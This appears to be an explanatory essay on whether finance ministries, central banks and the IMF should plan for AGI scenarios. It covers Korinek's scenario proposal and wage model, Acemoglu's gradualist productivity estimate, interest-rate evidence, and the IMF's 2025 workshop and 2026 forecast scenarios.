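# Should finance ministries, central banks and the IMF plan for AGI scenarios now?

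## 2023: Anton Korinek asks governments to plan for three AI futures

Finance ministries draw up government budgets, proposing what to tax, what to spend and how much to borrow. Central banks set interest rates, mainly to keep inflation low, and in many countries they also supervise the banks. Nearly every country belongs to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that cannot meet their foreign payments, reviews its members' economies and publishes forecasts.

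Finance ministries, central banks and the IMF plan mostly from a baseline, a single projection of growth, prices and employment. A ministry that expects 2% growth a year uses that figure to work out what its taxes will bring in and which pensions it can afford. Officials also study alternatives, such as a recession or a jump in oil prices, but usually as departures from the baseline that fade after a few years. In scenario planning, they instead describe several futures that they cannot rule out, without having to agree on which is coming. They then work out what the institution would have to do in each and look for steps that would help in more than one.

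In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia proposed that economic policymakers plan this way for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. His proposal appeared in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*.

### The proposal

Korinek started from a disagreement among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work laid the foundations of present-day AI, had said in May 2023 that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, but others doubted it. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) traced part of the uncertainty to whether there is a limit to how complex a task the human brain can perform. If there is no limit, workers can keep moving to harder work as machines take over easier work, which is roughly what has happened since the Industrial Revolution. If the brain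 is a computer of finite capacity, machines that keep improving will eventually be able to do even the hardest tasks people can perform.

He drew three scenarios from this. In business as usual, AI automates some mental work, and the displaced workers move into jobs that are, on average, more productive than their old ones. In the two AGI scenarios, AI becomes able to do all human work, after 20 years in one and within five in the other. He called the 20-year scenario "baseline", although no finance ministry's baseline included AGI. Output grows at its usual pace under business as usual and far faster in both AGI scenarios. Wages rise at first in all three, then plummet in the AGI scenarios as the economy gets close to full automation.

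Korinek asked governments to take fairly modest steps. They should test how their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules would hold up in each scenario, and reform them where they would fail. That might mean gradual changes, or new schemes such as a small basic income that a government could increase if necessary. Teams of experts should regularly revise the probability of each scenario by tracking AI's scores on technical tests, investment in chips and research, firms' use of AI, and eventually productivity and employment statistics. Korinek presented the wage and output paths as illustrations of what is possible. He noted that change might be slowed by regulation, slow-moving organisations, chip shortages, and a public that may want to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers even when machines could do the work.

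### A race between automation and capital

The paths came from a model that Korinek built with the economist Donghyun Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs for each task. A rising threshold separates the tasks that machines can do from those that still require people. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one adds little to output when another is scarce.

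Automation then affects wages in two ways. It raises output, because abundant machines take over work that scarce people used to do, and this lifts wages. It also crowds workers into the tasks that remain, which lowers them. Investment works in the workers' favour: the more capital there is (machines, computers, buildings), the scarcer labour is beside it. Workers earn more than machines as long as

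K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ),

where K is the capital stock, L the supply of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. Once automation pushes the right-hand side past the left, some people have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and the wage drops to what a machine earns.

Korinek and Suh start with machines able to do 61% of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. At that capital stock, labour stops being scarce when the automated share reaches 4.6/5.6, or 82%. In the five-year scenario, the share rises in a straight line from 61% to 100%, so it would pass 82% before the end of the third year if nobody invested. New investment delays this only slightly, and the simulated wage collapse comes after about three years, well before all tasks are automated. Under the wage formula, wages fall from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5 after the collapse, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

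| Scenario | Pace of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in step with output |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | The same take-off, sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |

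A fourth simulation, which the magazine article left out, may be the most useful for a planner. In it, AI quickly automates a large part of work, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse, but capital accumulates, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce again and wages recover. A government facing that future would need to support workers on a very large scale, but only temporarily.

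The collapse depends on several assumptions, mainly that the list of human tasks is finite. If the list is endless, Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever, provided automation is not too fast. With their parameters, the limit is about 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages grow fastest at about half that pace. They also assume that a machine does an automated task exactly as well as a person, and that firms hire machines as soon as the technology allows. If society reserves enough jobs for people, wages can keep growing even under AGI. Other extensions of the model make the outlook for wages worse. For example, if a fixed resource such as minerals takes a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even at the business-as-usual pace of automation.

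The model provides no evidence about when AGI will come, because the 5-year and 20-year timelines are Hinton's figures, which the authors used as inputs. The 18% growth is not a forecast either. It follows from assuming that capital keeps earning 50% a year before depreciation however much of it there is, compared with about 16% at the start. The model does show that wages can fall steeply while output soars, and that this can happen before machines are able to do everything. I think most economists would accept that this narrower result is hard to dismiss on its own terms.

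### Why prepare for something that may not happen

Korinek's argument for planning does not depend on believing that AGI is near. He argues, roughly, that informed people disagree widely, that the three scenarios call for very different taxes and safety nets, which governments take years to build, and that plans cost little. Though "highly uncertain", he gave each scenario a better than 10% chance, and he repeated the figure in October 2024 in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides. If each chance is only just over 10%, there is plenty of room for futures that resemble none of the three. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal add in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024) that the change may come slowly and then suddenly, so a government that waits for the finished technology may be too late to soften the damage. Korinek's own 2024 essay of the same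 title recommends looking for strategies that work tolerably well in every scenario.

Put as a rule, a government should prepare if

probability × avoidable loss > cost of preparing.

"Avoidable" harm is only the harm that the preparation would prevent. In an invented example, a ministry spends $50 million on a planning team, draft laws and a payment system that reaches every adult. If AGI came within five years, having these ready would prevent $10 billion of losses. At a probability of 10%, the expected benefit is $1 billion, twenty times the cost. The spending remains worthwhile down to a probability of 0.5%, so it would be justified even if Korinek's 10% were five times too high.

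Now suppose the ministry is considering a permanent tax reform that would prevent the same $10 billion loss but cost $4 billion in discouraged investment. The break-even probability is 40%, so the decision depends on when the ministry expects AGI to arrive.

The rule's main weakness is that its inputs are hard to estimate. There are no past AGIs from which to derive the probabilities, and the forecasts that people use instead change a great deal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for a general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by late 2024. The avoidable loss may be even harder to estimate. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household owns all the capital and does all the work, so it grows richer even as its wages collapse. In a real economy, many people own little besides their labour and would be harmed, and the size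 of that harm depends on politics that the model leaves out. A ministry can quickly disband a planning team, but some preparations, such as a new entitlement, are hard to undo because voters soon depend on them. For such measures, waiting for better information has value, as long as the warning signs come early enough to act on. Korinek's small, expandable basic income is an attempt to limit this problem, though even a small one needs permanent funding.

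### How the dates look in late 2026

Korinek's five-year timeline ends in December 2028, and his twenty-year timeline in December 2043. Leading figures at Google DeepMind, one of the main AI developers, now expect some form of AGI close to the earlier date. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* covers an interview in which Legg defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human thought, three to six years later. By November 2026, his provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 had reached 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, defines AGI more demandingly, as human-level ability across a broad range of mental skills. Kanchwala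 (2026) reported in the autumn that Hassabis expected it in two to three years, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records at predicting world events), got much later answers in spring 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming the milestone is reached this century. The milestone set a high bar, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile across non-physical work and, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), to do so at no more than five times the cost of a human.

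Part of the gap therefore comes from the definitions. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive when he predicts without fulfilling Korinek's five-year scenario, in which machines can do all human work. But wages in the model fall before automation is complete, so a planner cannot ignore minimal AGI.

Recent track records somewhat favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow. Predicting 18 months of technical progress correctly is also much easier than predicting when machines will be able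 to do every job. The forecasts of 2026 give no reason to drop either of Korinek's AGI scenarios, and the five-year one seems less far-fetched than it did when he published it.

### From an article to a research programme

In September 2024 Korinek set out a much longer list of problems in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024), a paper for a conference of the IMF and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. He assumes that AGI arrives and describes eight challenges that would follow. Two of them, income distribution and macroeconomic policy (both government budgets and monetary policy), directly concern finance ministries and central banks. Unemployment benefits, pensions and, in many countries, health cover depend on having worked, so governments would need ways to support people that do not depend on employment. They would have to raise less revenue from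 wages and more from capital or new kinds of value-added tax, just as spending needs rose. Central banks might find unemployment much less useful as a guide to inflation. The other six challenges concern education, political stability, competition, intellectual property, the environment and global governance.

Korinek has also worked to draw other economists into the subject. With Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, he wrote *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), which names nine "Grand Challenges", from growth and income distribution to the transition itself. Transformative AI means AI that changes growth, work and incomes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. The three also organised a conference at Stanford in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network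 of academic economists. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they recount telling contributors to assume that the technology exists and to work out the consequences. The sixteen resulting studies are therefore conditional analysis, and their number is not evidence of how many economists expect such AI to arrive. NBER rules also barred policy recommendations. At the University of Virginia, Korinek directs EconTAI, a research initiative on the same subject.

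The IMF ran its own scenario exercise in December 2025, and Korinek gave the keynote at a Bank of England conference on AI and monetary policy in June 2026. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, described two opposing pressures on the neutral interest rate, the real rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Heavy investment in AI raises it, while workers who fear for their jobs save more, which lowers it. Where AI disrupts particular groups of workers, he argued, government spending and taxes are the better remedy, because an interest rate affects the whole economy. Under full AGI, the neutral rate would equal the productivity of machines minus their depreciation. With the 2024 model's numbers, that is 40% a year, which mainly shows how far the model's parameters are from anything a central bank could use. His work with the economist Lee Lockwood on public budgets is more concrete.

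Korinek now works for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has an interest in the subject. He joined its economic advisory council in 2025 (UVA Darden 2025) and has since taken leave from his professorship to study transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute, the company's research and outreach arm. When it announced that appointment, Anthropic said it was convinced that extremely powerful AI is coming far sooner than many people think, a belief that also helps it attract investors and customers. Korinek's Bank of England slides disclose the post and state that the views are his own, based on research at the university. The 2023 article and the model with Suh predate both appointments, and any economist can check the algebra. His probabilities are a matter of judgement, so readers have more reason to want a second opinion on them from someone without a stake in the answer.

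## 2024 and 2025: the case that AI's effects will be gradual

The best-known case for gradual effects comes from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which he first circulated in 2024, he estimates that AI will raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.66% over ten years. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of technical progress. The gain is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which a finance ministry would hardly notice in its revenues.

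### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in parts of an economy add up. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, productivity as a whole rises by about 0.5%. For AI, the sum is

exposed tasks × share worth automating × cost saving = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066.

The 19.9% is the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. The 23% is the share of work within the abilities of image-recognition systems that would be cheaper to automate than to leave to people. It comes from a study of computer vision, but Acemoglu applies it to AI in general. The 14.4% is based on experiments with call-centre staff and office writers, which suggested an average saving of 27% on labour. Since labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks, the saving on their total cost is 0.27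 × 0.535, or 14.4%.

Acemoglu expects firms to automate work worth 4.6% of the economy and to save about a seventh of its cost. He also thinks the experiments overstate AI's benefits, because they covered easy tasks with a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the productivity gain to roughly 0.55%. He still gave that figure in June 2026, in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). GDP would rise by more, 1% to 1.5%, because firms would also invest.

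If AI learns to do more tasks, the exposed share grows, and cheaper and more reliable models make more of that share worth automating. The average saving could rise or fall, since AI may help less with the added tasks. Acemoglu has shifted his view somewhat. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that the recent acceleration had surprised him and that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years. If firms automated all of that 10%, the formula would give 1.4%, about twice the original estimate. But in an essay published the same month, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he still expected AI to replace less than 5% of work completely. The two statements are consistent if firms have people keep doing about half of the work AI can do.

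However, even if AI could do every task and firms automated all of them, a 14.4% saving would raise TFP in this formula by only 14.4% over the decade, or under 1.4% a year. Growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios settles at 18% a year. No choice of task share can close that gap, because Hulten's theorem adds up small savings on what the economy already does. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth accelerates because machines can build more machines without being limited by a shortage of workers. The formula also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's whole economic impact while setting aside the channels that matter most.

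Acemoglu more or less concedes the point about scope, telling Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. His 0.66% is therefore an estimate for a decade without AGI, so it is not evidence that AGI will not come.

### Why other forecasts are higher

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the formula Acemoglu had used and got a gain ten times as large as his. MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists their inputs alongside Acemoglu's and those used in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

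| Forecast | Exposed share | Share worth automating | Saving per task | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
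| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so 0.80 means that a task becomes 55% cheaper. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of the share of tasks exposed to AI is three times Acemoglu's, their estimate of the share of those worth automating is about twice his, and their estimate of the saving is 50% larger. None of these differences is outlandish, but multiplied together they produce the factor of ten.

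The formula is also easy to misuse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to project a productivity gain of 175% on exposed tasks. Multiplying that by an exposed share of 19.9% and a labour share of 57% gives an economy-wide gain of about 20% in ten years. But this calculation assumes that firms automate every exposed task and treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 36% of the original time to do the same work, a saving of 64%. Using that saving and Acemoglu's 23% for the share of exposed tasks that firms automate, the economy-wide gain falls to 1.7%.

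The OECD's projections lie between Acemoglu's and the optimists'. Its economists estimated in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's figure. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues extended the work to the G7 countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025). They expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in output per worker in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, where finance and other knowledge-intensive services are a smaller part of the economy. Output per worker rises faster than TFP when firms also invest.

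The OECD's estimates are higher for two main reasons. Its economists assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30% more productive, and they apply this gain to the whole cost of a task, arguing that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. The resulting gain per task is about twice Acemoglu's 14.4%. They also expect much wider use, with between 30% and about 60% of American firms using AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether it spreads like electricity, like computers and the internet, or like mobile phones.

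Investment banks and consultancies forecast larger effects. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. MIT Sloan contrasts this with Acemoglu's forecast of about 1% for the United States. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how much work AI will take over. Goldman's economists estimated in 2023 that AI could eventually do about a quarter of current work, five times the share Acemoglu thinks is worth automating within a decade.

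Bottlenecks are another reason to expect gradual change. Suppose a job has ten steps of an hour each and AI makes five of them instant. The job still takes five hours, so output per worker can at most double, however good AI gets at the other five steps. Whole economies behave somewhat like this. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that 50% to 80% of tasks are exposed to AI in finance, publishing and similar services, but only about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. Once people have all the cheap software and legal advice they want, growth depends on the things that remain hard to improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model by Jones and Tonetti in which such bottlenecks slow growth even though AI can automate research as well as production. The argument weakens if AI and robots eventually take over the remaining steps too, so it is a stronger reason to expect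 slow change than to expect a small eventual effect.

### Pay depends on which tasks go

A small productivity gain can still come with large losses for some workers. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Neil Thompson argue that automation's effect on pay depends on whether it removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. Their examples in *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) are two clerical occupations that, 40 years ago, computers seemed equally likely to eliminate.

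Software took over accounting clerks' simplest work, such as filing and basic arithmetic. Fewer people could do the remaining work of reconciling difficult accounts and solving problems. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the expert work of tracking and pricing, leaving mostly counting and shelving. More people could do that work, so employment rose by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

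Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018, measuring expertise by the specialised vocabulary in each task's description. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. A ministry can therefore learn little from Acemoglu's 4.6% about who will need help. It also can't assume that new jobs will remove the need for help, because the people who take them are usually not the ones who lost the old ones.

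In an interview with Frueh, *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, Autor also criticised OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is narrower than the definition used here. He thinks building such systems is a poor goal, because the most valuable tools let people do what they otherwise could not, as aircraft did. His objection leaves open whether developers will reach that goal. Autor and Thompson still plan for AGI in much the way Korinek asks. They treat a future in which human expertise loses its economic value as one of two broad scenarios, and they recommend hedges that would be useful in either.

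### What interest rates reveal about expectations

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test in 2023 that needs no list of tasks, and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many investors expected AI to make everyone rich, long-term interest rates should already be high. In the simplest version,

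real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth.

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Impatience is how much more people value consumption now than later, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Expected catastrophe also raises the rate, because people who doubt they will be alive have little reason to save. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add about two percentage points.

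Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation from many countries to show that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. In early 2023, ten-year American inflation-linked bonds yielded around 1.5%, and the authors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI for decades. From mid-2023 to the end of 2025, the yield stayed mostly between 1.5% and 2.5%. The rise from roughly −1% in 2021 has ordinary explanations. Central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation and reduced their bond holdings, and governments borrowed heavily. Heavy investment in AI data centres may also have raised yields, even if investors expect only modest growth from it.

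The test works well against the claim that investors are confident of an imminent take-off, but much less well against Korinek, who gave the five-year scenario a probability of only a little over 10%. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in five years' time. Expected average growth over the life of a ten-year bond then rises by 0.4 percentage points (0.1 × 8 × 0.5), and so does the yield if γ is 1. Ordinary changes in monetary policy move yields by more than that.

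The formula also fits the level of interest rates poorly. With the same parameters, it gives 3% in normal times, more than these bonds have paid for most of the past 15 years, so only changes in the rate are informative. Worried workers could also save more, as Korinek described, which could hold rates down even while AI enriched the owners of capital. Investors may also have little incentive to correct a mistake, since they would already be rich or dead when a bet on AGI paid off.

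Economists who believe AI is advancing very quickly can also forecast relatively low growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable expectation, which is still more than double the growth in official projections such as the Congressional Budget Office's baseline for the United States.

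### Jobs and productivity in 2026

So far the statistics mostly match what the gradualists expected. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), four economists at the US Federal Reserve reviewed the evidence up to about June 2026. They found small and somewhat mixed effects on employment. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the improvement mostly predates generative AI. The clearest effects come from the AI investment boom, which has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to show up in headline inflation. Firms are adopting AI quickly, but most use it little or not at all.

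Young workers may be an exception. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that there was still no widespread displacement, but that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind that of their peers. It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. Autor told Frueh that employment of software developers peaked in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, and that hiring of young people has slowed in every sector.

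Acemoglu attributes the lag to the long time organisations take to turn a capability into something useful. In the essay carried by Huxiu, he gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech recognition program that reached 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers gained little from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems. AI is spreading faster, at least in casual use. Autor reckons that at least half of workers already use it on the job.

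These data count against one version of Korinek's five-year scenario. If the scenario starts in December 2023, Korinek and Suh's simulation has wages collapsing after about three years, which is now. Nothing like that has happened, so the simulation was wrong to assume either that machines would take over tasks so quickly or that firms would adopt them at once. The data are consistent with the 20-year scenario, which looks much like business as usual after three years. Carollo and colleagues themselves think that most of the labour-market transition is still to come and that AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

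### A low forecast and a less likely future

Even if Acemoglu's 0.66% is exactly right as a central estimate, a ministry could still believe there is a 5% chance of something close to AGI, in which case the formula would no longer apply. The central estimate doesn't provide that probability or the other two terms in the expected-loss rule. To argue against planning, a gradualist would have to show that AGI is so improbable that even a small team is a waste of money, or that nothing a ministry does beforehand would help.

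If firms took years to adopt capable AI, governments would have some warning, which strengthens the case for waiting before a costly tax reform. Some measures are worthwhile even if AI's effects are gradual. Autor favours wage insurance, which temporarily pays displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs half the difference between their old and new wages. An American trial for workers who had lost jobs to trade got people back to work quickly and, he says, more than paid for itself.

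Acemoglu seems to see no contradiction between a low forecast and early action. In July 2026 he signed an open letter that Korinek had helped to organise. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, also signed. In the letter, printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand transformative AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people.

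By signing the letter, Acemoglu accepted that such a transformation is possible within a decade and that governments should act before they know whether it will happen. The letter gives no probability and does not mention AGI, scenario planning or any particular tax or benefit. Acemoglu said he signed to redirect AI away from AGI, which, according to Axios, he called an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work "in all but name". Redirecting AI is a different policy from preparing public finances for it, and his signature supports the latter only to the extent that the letter's term "institutions" includes tax systems and safety nets.

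The critics mostly objected to the call to steer AI. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution argued that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, a business partner of Brynjolfsson's welcomes the call to study transformative AI and rejects only the call to steer it. Neither objection applies to a ministry that works out, privately and at little cost, how it would pay pensions if revenue from wages fell sharply.

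## December 2025 to December 2026: the IMF and central banks take up scenarios

The IMF was studying AI's effects on work and public budgets well before it tried scenario planning. In January 2024, Mauro Cazzaniga and other IMF economists estimated that about 40% of jobs worldwide, and about 60% in advanced economies, were exposed to AI. They expected about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit, so exposure doesn't necessarily mean job loss. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, still cited both percentages in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* in October 2026.

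In a second staff note, published in June 2024, Fernanda Brollo and colleagues came closer to Korinek's proposal. They advised governments to prepare for highly disruptive outcomes as well as for business as usual, because nobody knew how fast AI would develop. In December 2025, the IMF brought economists and AI specialists together to work through what such outcomes might involve.

### The workshop of December 2025

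The IMF held the workshop on 10 and 11 December 2025 with EconTAI, Korinek's research initiative. The first day was open to all IMF staff, according to the IMF's *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Speakers included Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and specialists from RAND and Google DeepMind. Several economists also presented papers. The second day was a closed scenario exercise.

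Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues published *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* as an IMF Note in April 2026. The note builds on *AI Futures: Planning for Transformative Scenarios before They Hit*, an article for the Peterson Institute by Korinek and Era Dabla-Norris, a deputy director of the IMF's fiscal department.

About 30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders took part in the exercise, in six groups of seven or eight. Each group had one scenario and a few topics, such as jobs or capital flows. In the first session, they discussed what would happen if governments changed nothing, and in the second, how governments would or should respond. The outsiders came from the Federal Reserve Board, Google DeepMind, RAND, three American universities and a few research institutes and non-profits. The list of institutions includes no finance ministry, and the Federal Reserve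 is the only central bank on it.

Both scenarios covered five years and assumed that AI would reach the level of human experts within that time and would be technically able to do most mental and physical tasks by the early 2030s. The organisers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies and acknowledged that it was much faster than the median economic forecast. It is close to Korinek's five-year scenario, although he assumed that machines could do all human work.

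The scenarios differed in how AI spreads through firms and households. In "baseline diffusion", it spreads slowly and unevenly. Many countries restrict it and protect existing jobs. Licensing rules and the cost of human supervision limit its use in services, and safety standards keep robots off building sites. In 2027 investors lose faith in the AI companies' projections, and firms that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble.

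In "runaway diffusion", AI spreads quickly under light regulation, partly because AI agents do the work of introducing it. Robots build more robots, some firms have few or no employees, and a handful of large companies control the technology. People still do paid work in many parts of the economy, but employers increasingly see them as optional.

The word "baseline" is as misleading here as in Korinek's 2023 article. Barhoumi and colleagues themselves write that policymakers cannot assume a single baseline AI future.

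### What the participants expected

Participants expected output and productivity to rise in both scenarios, and by more under runaway diffusion. Under slow diffusion, they expected growth to vary widely between industries, with the least regulated ones growing fastest.

They also expected many people to lose their jobs in both. Under slow diffusion, unions, licences and political influence help older workers keep their jobs, while younger ones struggle to start careers and some give up looking. Several participants doubted that retraining would help much if the occupations people retrain for are shrinking too.

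Cheap robots would let rich countries bring manufacturing home, making it harder for poorer countries to develop by exporting goods made with cheap labour, as many have done. Capital would move to places with reliable electricity, clear rules and good data access. Migration from poorer to richer countries would probably decline under runaway diffusion, while under slow diffusion some displaced workers might move to countries that had not yet automated their jobs.

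One financial risk is that many people lose their wages and some default on mortgages and consumer loans, causing losses for banks. Another is that investors bid up AI shares and lend heavily to AI firms long before the productivity gains arrive. Equipment that becomes obsolete quickly is also poor security for a loan. A crash could therefore happen even if AI eventually delivers everything its developers promise.

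To address these concerns, Barhoumi and colleagues recommend that governments loosen the link between social insurance and employment, build payment systems that they can expand quickly, and protect their tax revenue as wages become a smaller part of income. They say central banks should make more use of scenarios, and financial supervisors should collect data on banks' exposure to AI and test whether banks could survive a fall in AI valuations. They also want the scenarios updated regularly, and near-real-time figures on AI use, investment and affected jobs so that officials can tell early which scenario is unfolding.

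All this is weak evidence about the future. The participants attached no probabilities to the scenarios and used no numerical model, so the "substantial" productivity gains could be almost any size. The note carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management.

The bigger problem for planners is that neither scenario includes slow technical progress. A measure that works in both should work whether adoption is fast or slow, but it may still waste money if AI stalls or improves only gradually. Korinek's 2023 proposal included a business-as-usual scenario for this reason. The exercise was better at finding weak points. Both scenarios put pressure on wage taxes and job-based insurance, which suggests that slow adoption would give governments more time but not remove the problem.

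### How far scenarios have entered the IMF's regular work

In October 2026 Georgieva gave a much more modest figure, writing that AI could add roughly half a percentage point a year to world growth in the coming decade. Over ten years, that would make the world economy about 5% larger than it would otherwise be. That annual gain is within the OECD's range for productivity growth, but far below what one would expect if machines could do most work by the early 2030s.

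The estimate concerns what is likely, while the workshop explored an extreme assumption, so they don't contradict each other. But they suggest very different tasks for a finance ministry. Half a point of extra growth would help the budget, whereas runaway diffusion would force the ministry to ask whether its main sources of revenue will survive. Georgieva partly connected the two by asking governments to re-examine their medium-term fiscal plans, since AI could raise growth while reducing labour income and eroding the tax base.

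The IMF also included three AI scenarios in its main global forecast, the October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*. *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026), an interview with the IMF economist Deniz Igan, gives the results, all relative to the IMF's baseline.

| Scenario | What happens | World GDP | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | AI adds 0.8% to global TFP in ten years, two-thirds of it in the first five | 0.6% higher by 2029, almost 1% in the long run | Inflation stays moderate |
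| Capacity bottlenecks | Asian hardware suppliers can't meet demand, and productivity gains come late | 0.2% higher by 2029 | US inflation up 0.4 points by 2028, the Federal Reserve's interest rate up about 0.7 points |
| Market correction | Productivity gains disappoint and US shares fall 20% | 1.1% lower by 2028 | GDP down 1.8% in the United States and 1.7% in Asian economies central to AI supply |

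Unlike the workshop's scenarios, these three have numbers that a ministry can put into its own forecasts. They are also far milder, and even the worst is comparable to an ordinary recession. They are about whether, and how soon, investment in AI pays off, so a ministry that tested its budget against them would learn how it copes with a stock-market crash but very little about the effects of a collapse in wages.

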